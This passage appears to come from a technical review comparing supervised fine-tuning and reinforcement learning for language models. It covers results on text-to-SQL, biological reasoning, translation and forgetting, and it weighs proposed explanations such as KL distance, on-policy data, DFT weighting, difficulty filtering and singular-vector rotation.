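Papicchio, Cagliero and colleagues (2025), in *Think2SQL*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on BIRD with SFT, with RL, and with SFT followed by RL. The SFT answers included reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The RL reward gave partial credit, so a query that returned all the right columns and one extra still earned something. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

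| Test | Before training | SFT | RL | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 47.6% | 49.4% | 56.1% | 53.7% |
| *Spider* | 77.6% | 79.9% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Spider-Syn (synonyms for schema words) | 70.3% | 77.4% | 76.9% | 79.4% |
| Spider-DK (unstated domain knowledge) | 65.2% | 65.2% | 73.1% | 68.7% |
| KaggleDBQA (real-world databases) | 24.7% | 38.0% | 43.6% | 44.1% |

SFT did not lower the score on any of these datasets, and it raised the score on KaggleDBQA by 13 points. This is evidence against the idea that SFT only memorises. Written reasoning probably matters here, as it did in the card game. When Papicchio and colleagues ran SFT without reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on BIRD fell to 44.3%, although the 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 38.2% to 42.7%.

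RL did better than SFT on most tests, but it also used far more data and compute. The SFT model trained on 913 examples for 20 minutes on four GPUs. The RL model trained on 9,007 questions, with 16 answers to each, for 60 hours on eight faster GPUs. RL therefore used about 360 times as many GPU-hours (480 compared with 1.3).

Papicchio and colleagues also limited each prompt to the tables that the question needed, to isolate reasoning from the search for the right tables. A model therefore could not err by choosing a familiar-looking but irrelevant table, so the results cover only part of the schema problem.

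### When SFT lowered the score

In *CogniSQL-R1-Zero* (Gajjar, Sikchi and colleagues, 2025), SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's accuracy on the BIRD development set from about 52% to 46%. The researchers trained it on 5,024 correct solutions to BIRD questions, with reasoning written by the larger model QwQ-32B. They attribute the loss to overfitting to QwQ-32B's reasoning style and to poor generalisation to unseen schemas.

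Their next experiment suggests that the teacher's style is the more likely cause. They sampled six answers to each training question from the 7-billion-parameter model itself, kept the 36,356 correct ones and ran SFT on those. Accuracy rose to 57.3%. Both SFT runs used BIRD's training databases and were tested on the same unseen ones, so unfamiliar schemas alone can't explain why only the second succeeded. But the second run also had seven times as many answers, which may have contributed to its success.

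RL reached 59.97%, but 1.6 points of that came from gradually weakening the KL penalty during training. Without this, RL scored 58.4%, about one point above SFT on the model's own answers. On a test of 1,500 questions, a score in this range has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so RL's lead could be due to chance. This is still the closest any of these text-to-SQL studies comes to a matched comparison. The experiment used only BIRD, so it doesn't show how either model would do on another dataset.

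In *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and Fauqueur (2025) used SFT to train Qwen-7B-Instruct on Clinton, a text-to-SQL dataset. The model's score on Clinton rose from 46.1% to 56.6%, but its score fell from 11.9% to 6.1% on BIRD, another text-to-SQL dataset, and from 49.0% to 45.3% on CRT-QA, a set of questions about tables. Adding reasoning to the training answers made the drop on BIRD smaller, but not the drop on CRT-QA. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned shortcuts specific to Clinton.

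Stoisser and colleagues then continued with RL, and the scores rose to 15.5% on BIRD and 56.1% on CRT-QA. But the RL stage trained on BIRD, so BIRD was no longer out-of-domain, and no SFT model had comparable training on it. They also lacked some of the databases, so they used OpenAI's o3-mini to judge the SQL in the tests. The same model supplied rewards during RL, so part of the improvement may come from fitting o3-mini's scoring.

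### RL across datasets without an SFT comparison

Chen, Gan and colleagues (*DualSQL*, September 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RL on 3,755 BIRD examples and also tested it on *Spider*. They first removed 2,715 questions that the model solved in all 16 attempts, which would have given RL almost nothing to learn from. They also removed 466 questions that a much stronger model never solved, but later corrected and restored some of these.

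| Version of Qwen3-8B | BIRD | *Spider* |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.9% | 78.9% |
| RL, one answer without tools | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| RL, with tools for querying the database | 69.6% | 82.7% |
| RL, with tools and a separate step for choosing tables and columns | 71.1% | 83.1% |

The simplest version gained 6.4 points on BIRD and 3.4 on Spider, so about half of the improvement carried over. The scores are averages of eight runs with a standard deviation below one point, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gains. The tools could help with schema shortcuts in particular, because a model can use them to read a few rows and check whether `amount` holds prices or item counts. But they added only 0.4 points on Spider.

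The usual scoring method understates this gain. It ignores duplicate rows and row order, and it marks a correct result wrong if the columns are in a different order. Chen and colleagues designed a stricter measure to fix these faults, and by that measure the tools added 1.9 points on *Spider*.

The study has no SFT model, so it shows only that RL on one text-to-SQL dataset can help on another. SFT might also have helped here, since Papicchio and colleagues' SFT model gained 2.3 points on *Spider* after training on far fewer examples.

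### Biological reasoning models

The fullest comparison outside mathematics and code comes from biology. For *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (Fesser, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026, the researchers trained more than 100 models on three tasks. They connected small language models, mainly Qwen3 with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, to frozen networks that encode DNA, gene activity or proteins. Each task had its own out-of-domain test:

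| Task | What the model does | What is new in the out-of-domain test |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | Works out how a genetic variant leads to a disease | Networks of molecular pathways |
| RNA | Chooses the best drug target from five genes, given a disease and a cell type | One disease, the liver cancer hepatoblastoma |
| Proteins | Predicts a protein's function | Two species |

These shifts are large because a new pathway may involve a different biological mechanism, whereas the same rules usually apply to new mathematics problems as to old ones.

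The researchers first ran SFT for between 1 and 32 epochs, or passes through the training data. On the DNA task, the smaller Qwen3 model's in-domain accuracy rose from about 68% after one epoch to 90% after 16. Its accuracy on new pathways peaked at about 73% after two to four epochs, then fell to 68% by epoch 32. On the RNA task, the larger model's in-domain accuracy rose from 78% to 91% over 16 epochs, while its accuracy on the new disease peaked at around epoch four. Fesser and colleagues report that out-of-domain accuracy fell roughly 18 points from its peak in their RNA experiments. The protein models also peaked earlier on new species than on familiar ones.

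Adding training examples looked safer than adding epochs. In a separate protein experiment, the researchers trained for a single epoch and increased the training set from 4,000 to 20,000 examples. The smaller model's score, which balances missed functions against false ones on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.17 to 0.23 in-domain and from 0.11 to 0.22 on new species. But one epoch on 20,000 examples is also the shortest run in the protein epoch experiment, so the models may have avoided the decline only because training stopped early.

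Fesser and colleagues chose SFT checkpoints by validation score, usually after four or eight epochs, and trained them with RL for up to 16 more epochs. RL generally improved both in-domain and out-of-domain scores. Out-of-domain accuracy rose by about 5 points on DNA, and the larger model's score on new protein species rose by about 0.08. Google's Gemma 4 E2B, which the researchers added to check the RNA results on another model family, gained 8 points in-domain and 15 on the new disease. Most of the improvement typically came in the first few epochs.

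Some of that improvement may be recovery from damage that SFT had done. The smaller DNA model started RL after eight SFT epochs, when its out-of-domain performance was already past its peak. The gains for Gemma and the protein model are also measured from the first RL checkpoint instead of the SFT model, so they would include recovery from any initial dip. The smaller Qwen3 model did dip at the start of RL on the RNA task.

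Fesser and colleagues also ran a more closely matched comparison, fixing the total at eight epochs and varying the split between SFT and RL. On the DNA task, one to three epochs of SFT followed by RL gave the best accuracy on new pathways, about 78%. Eight epochs of SFT gave 71% with the smaller Qwen3 model and 68% with Gemma. RL alone did worse than the mixtures, which fits the earlier finding that RL needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

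The researchers acknowledge that an RL epoch takes more computation than an SFT epoch, but the imbalance matters less here than in text-to-SQL. Extra SFT epochs lowered out-of-domain accuracy, so more training on the same SFT data would probably not have closed the gap with RL. Stronger baselines would be SFT stopped at its out-of-domain peak, which was about 73% in the earlier DNA experiment on a somewhat different amount of data, and SFT with many different answers per question, which closed the gap for Hou and colleagues.

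Training on general biology text before fine-tuning also helped, raising the smaller DNA model's out-of-domain accuracy by about 20 points after SFT and 8 after RL. This fits Marty and colleagues' idea that pretraining can make the intended solution easier to learn. The researchers trained LoRA adapters, small added matrices whose rank limits how much the model can change. SFT worked best with a rank of 64 or 256, while a rank of 16 was enough for RL.

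These results don't show which rules the models learned. Fesser and colleagues scored only final answers and say they can't fully separate biological reasoning from shortcuts. In the RNA task, for example, a model might favour genes that are often good drug targets and ignore the data on gene activity. Training a second model without those data would show how accurate such guesses can be. The RNA result also comes from a single unseen disease. The researchers repeated the runs with three random seeds, but that doesn't show whether another disease would give the same pattern.

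### Translation, documents and medicine

SFT can also do worse than RL when the test data come from the same source as the training data. *Reasoning Before Translation* (An, Jungo and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models to translate Swiss legal texts, using the same sentence pairs, about 20,000 of them, for SFT and RL. It scored the translations with COMET, a neural measure of translation quality.

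| Model | Before training | SFT on translations | SFT with reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.1 | 76.5 | 69.9 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 78.0 | 77.3 | 76.9 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.0 | 83.1 |

Neither form of SFT improved on the original models by this measure. If the researchers had tested only on a new kind of legal text, they might have mistaken this for a failure to generalise. The result for SFT with reasoning may partly reflect the training data, which paired DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with the official translation instead of R1's own. The reasoning could therefore lead to a different sentence from the one the model had to write.

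COMET and ChrF are also weak guides to legal quality. A legal expert's ratings of 240 translations had a correlation of only 0.24 with COMET and 0.05 with ChrF, the measure of overlapping characters that served as the RL reward.

An and colleagues also cite two studies with out-of-domain tests. Jungo and Fischer (2025) found that RL generalised better than SFT to document classes absent from training. If every training prompt listed the same classes, a model could memorise the labels, as with the jack in the card game. *Med-RLVR* (2025) compared the methods on multiple-choice medical questions, and RL was 8 points more accurate than SFT out of domain. That lead alone doesn't show whether SFT made the original model worse or improved it less than RL did.

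### RL's lead under different shifts

The next table shows RL's lead over SFT under each kind of shift. The figures from Papicchio and colleagues are for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Shift | Comparison | RL's lead, in points | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in the question | Papicchio and colleagues, Spider-Syn | −0.5 | Amount of data and computation |
| Reworded questions | Zhang and colleagues, SQL-R1 and OmniSQL | +2.6 | Training data |
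| New dataset | Papicchio and colleagues, *Spider* | +2.3 | Amount of data and computation |
| New dataset, real-world schemas | Papicchio and colleagues, KaggleDBQA | +5.6 | Amount of data and computation |
| Unstated domain knowledge | Papicchio and colleagues, Spider-DK | +7.9 | Amount of data and computation |
| New databases, same dataset | Papicchio and colleagues, BIRD | +6.7 | Amount of data and computation |
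| New databases, same dataset | Gajjar and colleagues, SFT on the model's own answers | +2.7 | Tuning of the KL penalty |
| Unseen schemas and subjects | Zhang and colleagues, SQL-R1 and OmniSQL | +2.5 | Training data |
| New biological pathways | Fesser and colleagues, smaller Qwen3 model | about +7 | Computation, and RL followed a short SFT stage |

Results were mixed on tests that mainly changed the wording. RL had no advantage in Papicchio and colleagues' test with synonyms, but both pure RL models that Zhang and colleagues tested beat the SFT model on reworded questions. The largest leads in the table came on tests that required unstated knowledge or involved new pathways. But the text-to-SQL figures don't show that RL transfers a larger share of what it learns. In Papicchio and colleagues' experiments, RL was 6.7 points ahead on BIRD, the dataset both models trained on, and its lead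 was smaller on three of the other four datasets. The simplest explanation is that the RL model, which used far more data and computation, learned more SQL and kept some of that advantage on the other datasets.

The biology results are harder to explain this way. On the DNA task, a short SFT stage followed by RL kept in-domain accuracy high and raised accuracy on new pathways. Across all three tasks, Fesser and colleagues found that RL checkpoints generally did better out-of-domain than SFT checkpoints with similar in-domain scores.

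## Why the two methods change a model differently

RL's lead in the biology experiments can't come only from how much each model learned in-domain. Researchers have proposed five explanations:

| Explanation | How RL differs from SFT | What the main tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The trained model stays closer to the base model | Loss of old skills |
| On-policy data | The training answers come from the current model | Loss of old skills |
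| Gradient | Unlikely reference tokens get no extra weight | Accuracy on other benchmarks in the training subject |
| Data selection | Questions the model always or never solves have no effect | Accuracy on new image datasets |
| Rotation | Training reverses some of SFT's changes to the weights | Accuracy under a changed card rule, and on other subjects |

A model can do well on new data because it kept a skill the base model already had, or because it learned a rule in training that also works elsewhere. Most of the evidence is about kept skills.

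### Distance from the base model

Many different models could answer a training question correctly every time, and some of them are much closer to the base model than others. Suppose the base model p₀ is right 25% of the time. For any model q that is always right,

KL(q ‖ p₀) = KL(q ‖ p₀ restricted to correct answers) + ln(1 / p₀(correct))

The last term is ln 4, or 1.39, whichever correct answers q gives. The other term is zero only if q gives the base model's correct answers in their original proportions, so the model that does this is nearest to the base model. If SFT instead teaches a single correct answer that the base model gave 1% of the time, the distance is ln 100, or 4.61, although the accuracy is the same.

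*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that RL tends to find the nearest of these models, even without a KL penalty. In its proof, each update discards the model's wrong answers and fits the model to the correct ones. The proof assumes a near-exact fit at every update and a class of models that neural networks don't generally belong to.

Ordinary gradient steps can lead to a model other than the nearest one. If the base model gives one correct answer 20% of the time and another 5%, the nearest model would give them 80% and 20% of the time. In a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, gradient training raises the common answer's probability faster than the rare one's and drifts towards using the common answer alone. The distance from the base model would then approach ln 5, or 1.61, still far below 4.61.

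To test the idea, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They ran dozens of SFT and RL configurations and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old skills. RL left the scores on old tasks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics. The SFT solutions in mathematics came from DeepSeek-R1, whose long reasoning differs greatly from the small model's usual answers.

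They also built a toy version with a small network that had learned to recognise both digits and clothing. They fine-tuned it to name any digit with the same parity as the one in the picture, so "4" was a correct answer to a picture of an 8. Then they tested how well it still recognised clothing. A curve based on KL divergence from the base model accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while changes in the weights and activations accounted for only 34% to 58%. For the language models, the same kind of curve accounted for 71%.

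Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the SFT labels that would keep the toy network as close as possible to its starting point. SFT on these labels preserved more of the old skill than RL did, and SFT on answers from an RL-trained network matched RL. These results suggest the answers used in SFT matter more than the loss function. They may also help explain why Hou and colleagues' SFT generalised better with many answers per prompt, since a spread of correct answers can be closer to the base model than a single one.

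However, the proof is about minimising KL(trained ‖ base), while the measurements use the reverse divergence, KL(base ‖ trained), to predict forgetting. Suppose training raises accuracy from 25% to 99% without changing the proportions among correct answers or among wrong ones. The first divergence is then 1.32 and the second is 2.89. At 99.9% accuracy they are 1.38 and 4.62, and the second grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. In the toy experiment, KL(trained ‖ base) predicted forgetting nearly as well (93%), so the mismatch makes little difference there, but the proof doesn't explain why KL(base ‖ trained) predicts forgetting.

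### How well distance predicts forgetting

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same predictor on two small language models and found a correlation of only 0.52 between distance and forgetting. That correlation combines three training tasks with very different scales, with distances reaching 1,255 on Countdown, an arithmetic game similar to General Points, but only 48 on the knowledge test MMLU. Within each task, the published figures give correlations of 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown, although each is based on only six models.

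Most of that agreement comes from the large gap between RL and SFT. The researchers also compared SFT on a larger model's answers with SFT on the starting model's own answers. In four of the six comparisons, the model that moved further forgot less. For example, Llama-3.2-1B moved 39.3 from its starting point after training on its own MMLU answers and lost 34.6 points on other tasks. After training on the larger model's answers, it moved 48.4 and lost 28.9 points. Distance therefore separates RL from SFT well but does not reliably predict which kind of SFT causes less forgetting.

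*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also reports mixed results. Greater distance came with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less forgetting of instruction-following on another. Each correlation was based on only six training runs, so either result could be due to chance.

A theorem in *TMS* (2026) limits how much a model's average score on an old task can change. If scores range from 0 to 1, the change is at most the average of √(2 × KL) over the old task's prompts. A KL divergence of 0.02 on every prompt therefore allows a change of up to 0.2, and a divergence above 0.5 allows any change. Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task's prompts instead, and say they don't know why it predicts damage on other tasks.

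Experiments that limit the distance directly are stronger evidence than correlations. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes severe forgetting after ordinary SFT, which left a 14-billion-parameter model worse than an untrained one with 1.5 billion. Adding a small KL penalty to SFT substantially reduced forgetting without slowing learning of the new task. A larger penalty nearly eliminated forgetting but impaired learning somewhat.

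The evidence is mixed on whether larger models forget less. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores fell as fine-tuning on GSM8K moved models further from their starting point, but the drop was smaller in larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the trade-off did not improve as model size increased from 3 to 14 billion parameters.

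### Forward and reverse KL

The two directions of KL divergence also offer a reason why training on the model's own answers might preserve old skills. Forward KL, KL(target ‖ model), averages over answers from the target, and reverse KL, KL(model ‖ target), averages over the model's own answers. Suppose the target puts 49.9% of its probability on answer A, 49.9% on answer C, and 0.2% on B, which lies between them. Two imperfect models compare as follows:

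| Model | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.39 | 1.44 |
| Concentrated on one peak | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

Forward KL favours the spread-out model because it heavily penalises missing an answer the target often gives. Reverse KL favours the concentrated model because the spread-out one often gives answer B, which the target almost never gives.

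SFT minimises forward KL, since its training answers come from the target distribution. RL with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL to an ideal model, in which each answer's probability is proportional to p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Based on the table, we might expect RL to forget more, because reverse KL can stay low even when the model gives almost no probability to a whole peak of the target.

Chen and colleagues therefore simulated a target with an old peak for existing skills and a new peak for the task being learned. When the model was a single bell curve, it had to leave the old peak to reach the new one. Once it had learned the new peak to a set level, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model had two bell curves, reverse KL moved the second to the new peak and left the first almost untouched, while forward KL took probability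 away from the first, which lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old peak. But reverse KL also caused forgetting if the second curve started far from the new peak.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) objects to comparing a forward objective that fits only new data with a reverse objective that fits a mixture including old behaviour. The difference in forgetting could then come from the targets as well as the direction of KL. The objection seems to apply to this simulation, because its forward version drew data only from the new peak. The simulation also puts both peaks in the answers to one prompt, whereas a language model's old skills mostly concern other prompts. The simulation shows that reverse KL can preserve an old peak, but not that it does so in a language model.

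### Training on the model's own answers

The language-model experiments are more convincing. Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, then tested them on the other two tasks as well as on mathematics and safety. For SFT, they used correct answers generated by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They also ran REINFORCE, a simple RL method, with a weight of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. In each cell below, the first number is the change in points on the training task and the second is the average change on the other tasks.

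| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | +25.2, −27.8 | +11.1, −38.5 | +25.5, −36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE | +17.8, −7.7 | +8.6, +0.1 | +7.5, +0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | +18.4, −3.4 | +14.6, +0.2 | +60.4, +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | +24.2, −5.6 | +9.4, −14.6 | +10.4, −29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE | +5.7, −2.9 | +6.4, +0.6 | +11.9, +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | +17.0, −0.2 | +8.4, −0.2 | +29.2, +0.3 |

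In several cases, models trained with GRPO learned far more than those trained with REINFORCE, but models trained with either method forgot little, so GRPO's way of computing advantages seems to help with learning more than with preserving old skills. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference to forgetting, except in the Llama models trained on IFEval.

Some of the losses after SFT probably come from the way the models answer. SFT on Countdown reduced Llama-3.1-8B's win rate in AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary conversation, from 41.6% to zero, whereas after RL on the same task it was 42.0%. A model that had only become worse at conversation would still win sometimes, so the SFT model may have been giving Countdown-style answers to everything.

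Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. To separate these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. REINFORCE, trained only on the model's own correct answers, gave a trade-off similar to GRPO's. SimPO, which learns from a fixed set of right and wrong answers by other models, behaved like SFT. This suggests that the source of the answers matters more than learning from wrong ones, although the comparison covers only one task.

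The answers also have to stay up to date with the model as it changes. Chen and colleagues sampled correct answers from the starting model once and then ran SFT on them for two epochs. In principle, this should lead to the nearest model that is always correct, but it caused severe forgetting. One likely reason is that repeated training on a small sample raises the probability of those exact answers instead of reproducing the full range of answers the model would give. The measured distances support this explanation, since Llama-3.2-1B moved 39.3 on MMLU after SFT on the starting model's answers and only 4.1 after GRPO.

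Sampling fresh answers at the start of each epoch was enough for SFT to match or exceed the accuracy of ordinary SFT on the new task, with little or no forgetting. Models trained with SFT on answers saved from an RL run learned slightly less than models trained with RL and forgot slightly more. Fresh answers also helped in the rejection-sampling experiment in *DeepSeekMath*, but there the benefit was in learning the task itself.

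On-policy distillation trains a model on its own answers without a reward. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer, and a teacher model gives its probabilities for the next token at each point. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, often by minimising reverse KL. This gives the student information about every token, which a final reward does not. The student also trains on the sequences it writes, including its mistakes, unlike in SFT.

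*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* describes a version called self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the teacher is also given a worked demonstration. According to its literature review, this reduced forgetting while the student learned new skills. The method uses on-policy data without a reward, so this result supports the view that RL's reward isn't essential for preserving old skills. However, a student trained by a poor teacher would also learn the teacher's errors.

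### The SFT gradient as a policy gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, look for the difference in the update itself. SFT on a reference answer y* follows the gradient of ln p(y*). The same gradient can be written as an average over answers y sampled from the model:

∇ ln p(y*) = E[ (1 / p(y)) · 1[y = y*] · ∇ ln p(y) ]

The term 1[y = y*] is 1 if the sampled answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. In this form, SFT looks like RL with an exact-match reward multiplied by a weight of 1/p. Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's poor generalisation to this weight, because it becomes very large when the reference answer is unlikely.

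The weight is less extreme than it looks. An answer with probability 0.01 has a weight of 100, but the model would sample it only once in 100 tries, so the two factors cancel on average. SFT also never samples answers this way. Still, SFT responds more strongly to an unlikely reference token than to a likely one.

Wu and colleagues' correction, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token and treats this multiplier as a constant:

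L = −Σₜ constant(pₜ) · ln pₜ

A logit is the score that a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. In SFT, the gradient on the reference token's logit has size 1 − p, and in DFT it has size p(1 − p):

| Probability of the reference token | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

SFT responds about twice as strongly to the unlikely token as to the likely one. DFT responds about 25 times as strongly to the likely token as to the unlikely one, so tokens to which the model assigns low probability have little effect on training.

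The researchers trained five models on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a large collection of mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The last row shows results after three epochs of training on about 45,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, filtered for correctness.

| Model and data | Before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, NuminaMath | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
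| Llama-3.1-8B, NuminaMath | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, NuminaMath | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, R1's solutions | 15.9% | 29.2% | 38.2% |

DFT also beat SFT at all four learning rates tested, so a badly chosen learning rate doesn't explain the gap. But the choice of data explains part of it. With R1's solutions, SFT's gain grew from 2.1 to 13.2 points, and DFT's lead over SFT fell from 13.6 to 9.0. NuminaMath was evidently a weak dataset for SFT, which made DFT look better by comparison. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) reports that training on solutions with high reward scores can make small models worse at mathematics, under DFT as well as SFT.

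The scoring method may also favour DFT. Wu and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1, so each model picked tokens at random according to its own probabilities. DFT pushes the probabilities of many likely tokens close to 1, so a DFT model makes fewer random errors. Testing both models again, with each always picking the most likely token, would show how much of DFT's lead remains.

DFT's derivation applies to whole answers, but the successful method weights individual tokens. Weighting by the probability of the whole answer left Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 15.8%, no better than before training. A 300-token solution in which each token has a probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, so the weighting shrinks the loss to almost zero. RL that rewarded only a word-for-word copy of the reference solution would fail for the same reason. In practice, RL avoids this problem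 by accepting any correct solution, a difference that DFT doesn't address.

DFT's success therefore seems to come from learning less from surprising tokens. This helps when those tokens are noise or matters of style, but hurts when they contain new information. On factual questions from Natural Questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

Other studies describe similar limits. *PriFT* (2026) shows that under DFT the probabilities of likely tokens rise rapidly towards 1, while those of many unlikely tokens stay near zero. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that DFT's objective approximates the RL objective more closely than SFT's does, but warns that DFT can concentrate on a shrinking part of the data and become unstable. In the synthetic experiments of *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026),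 DFT did better than SFT when the examples were too hard for the amount of data, but SFT overtook it as the amount of data grew.

### Implicit selection of medium-difficulty examples

RL also ignores some training material, but it filters out whole questions. In GRPO, a question has no effect if the model's answers are all right or all wrong. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose that this filter explains RL's advantage. They sampled eight answers to each question and called it easy if all were correct, hard if none were, and medium otherwise.

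They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images and text. In one task, it learned to name the objects in photographs, and the out-of-domain tests used artistic pictures and unusually difficult photographs. In the other, it learned to locate an object from a description, and the tests used two datasets with different kinds of descriptions.

The first experiment used SFT on equally large sets of easy, medium and hard examples. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on hard photographs raised its in-domain accuracy by 7.1 points but lowered its accuracy on artistic pictures by 14.1. Training it on medium photographs raised in-domain accuracy by 7.3 points and accuracy on artistic pictures by 1.4. SFT could therefore teach the task without lowering accuracy on new data.

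Lu and colleagues then compared SFT on all the data, GRPO on all the data, and SFT on filtered data. The table gives the average accuracy on the four out-of-domain tests.

| Model | Start | SFT, all data | GRPO, all data | SFT, medium | SFT, easy and medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.7% | 56.5% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.1% | 57.6% | 59.5% | 60.4% | 61.1% |

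(The paper prints 62.1% for the last cell, but its four scores average 61.1%.)

Filtering the SFT data was enough to match or beat RL on average. The improvement came from removing the hard examples. SFT didn't need to copy RL's preference for medium ones, and it did best when the training data still included the easy examples, which GRPO ignores. Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the ordinary training data but produced larger gradients than the others. Some may have had ambiguous or wrong labels, in which case SFT would have learned noise that RL could not learn.

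The table also shows that RL gained little on new data. The 7-billion-parameter model improved by only 0.4 points on average, and its accuracy on artistic pictures fell from 57.3% to 51.4%. Most of RL's lead came from SFT getting worse. When the researchers updated all the weights of the smaller model instead of training small adapters, GRPO scored 50.6% on artistic pictures, compared with 45.0% for SFT on medium examples. Filtering therefore doesn't explain the whole difference in every setting.

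### Rotation of singular vectors

The fifth explanation concerns the weight matrices inside the network. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix W as a sum:

W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each singular vector vᵢ is a direction in the input, uᵢ is the corresponding direction in the output, and the singular value σᵢ is the factor by which the matrix scales inputs along vᵢ. Suppose a matrix triples the first of two inputs and leaves the second unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. If training rotates the singular vectors so that the matrix triples the second input instead, the singular values stay the same, but the matrix now amplifies a different feature.

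Jin and colleagues found that singular values stayed nearly constant during both SFT and RL, while rotations of the singular vectors correlated with the loss and recovery of out-of-domain accuracy. To test this, they put the pretrained model's singular vectors back into the SFT model and kept the singular values from SFT. Restoring the first and last layers affected out-of-domain accuracy more than restoring the middle ones. The vectors with the largest singular values seemed to matter most for general skills. Putting the SFT model's singular vectors into the RL-trained model undid the benefit of RL.

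These interventions are weaker evidence than they seem. If the singular values have hardly changed, restoring all the old vectors almost recreates the old matrix, so the old skills should return. Similarly, giving the RL model all of the SFT model's vectors nearly turns it back into the SFT model. The partial restorations are more informative because they suggest where in the network the important changes occurred, but they don't explain why SFT causes these rotations or why RL would reverse them.

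Jin and colleagues also checked whether the pattern of loss and recovery extends beyond the card game. They ran SFT on a public set of reasoning solutions, then RL on mathematics, and tested the models on science, general knowledge, instruction-following, safety and truthfulness. Qwen2.5-7B's average on these tests fell from 55.3 at its best SFT checkpoint to 51.1 at the end of SFT, then rose to 54.6 after RL.

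The average combines benchmarks that changed very differently. The IFEval score fell from 61.4 to 52.1 and recovered only to 52.3. The score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 67.1 to 65.7 and then rose to 71.4, above its earlier peak. "Recovery" therefore describes the average better than any particular skill, and some of the improvement went beyond regaining what was lost.

Another proposal is that RL changes only a few weights while SFT changes nearly all of them. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this pattern in their own experiments to rounding. The weights were stored in bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, so many of RL's small updates were rounded away. When they repeated the training with a more precise format, accuracy was the same but RL's updates were no longer limited to a few weights.

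### Keeping a skill and learning a rule

The card game shows why preserving old skills is different from learning a rule that transfers. Because the jack is always worth 10 in training, a model that reads its value and one that always uses 10 can have the same SFT loss, the same reward and the same KL divergence from the base model in either direction. The same questions are also easy or hard for both models, and DFT gives their tokens the same weights. None of these quantities can show which model will succeed when the jack's value changes to 5.

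Distance from the base model can still matter indirectly. The base model may already be able to read a value from the prompt, and a smaller change may leave that ability intact. Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiment supports this, because a model trained with a fixed prompt could follow new names for the moves when training penalised changes to the weights. On-policy data could also help by keeping the changes small. Together, these two explanations account fairly well for the drop in accuracy when Chu and colleagues continued SFT.

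The five explanations don't account for the improvement after RL. A model that only preserved its skills would have stayed at its starting score, but Chu and colleagues' model completed 3 city routes before RL and 14 after. RL must have taught it something it could use in new cities, perhaps how to recognise landmarks better or follow directions more reliably. The explanations describe conditions that might make such learning easier, but none predicts which rule a model will learn.

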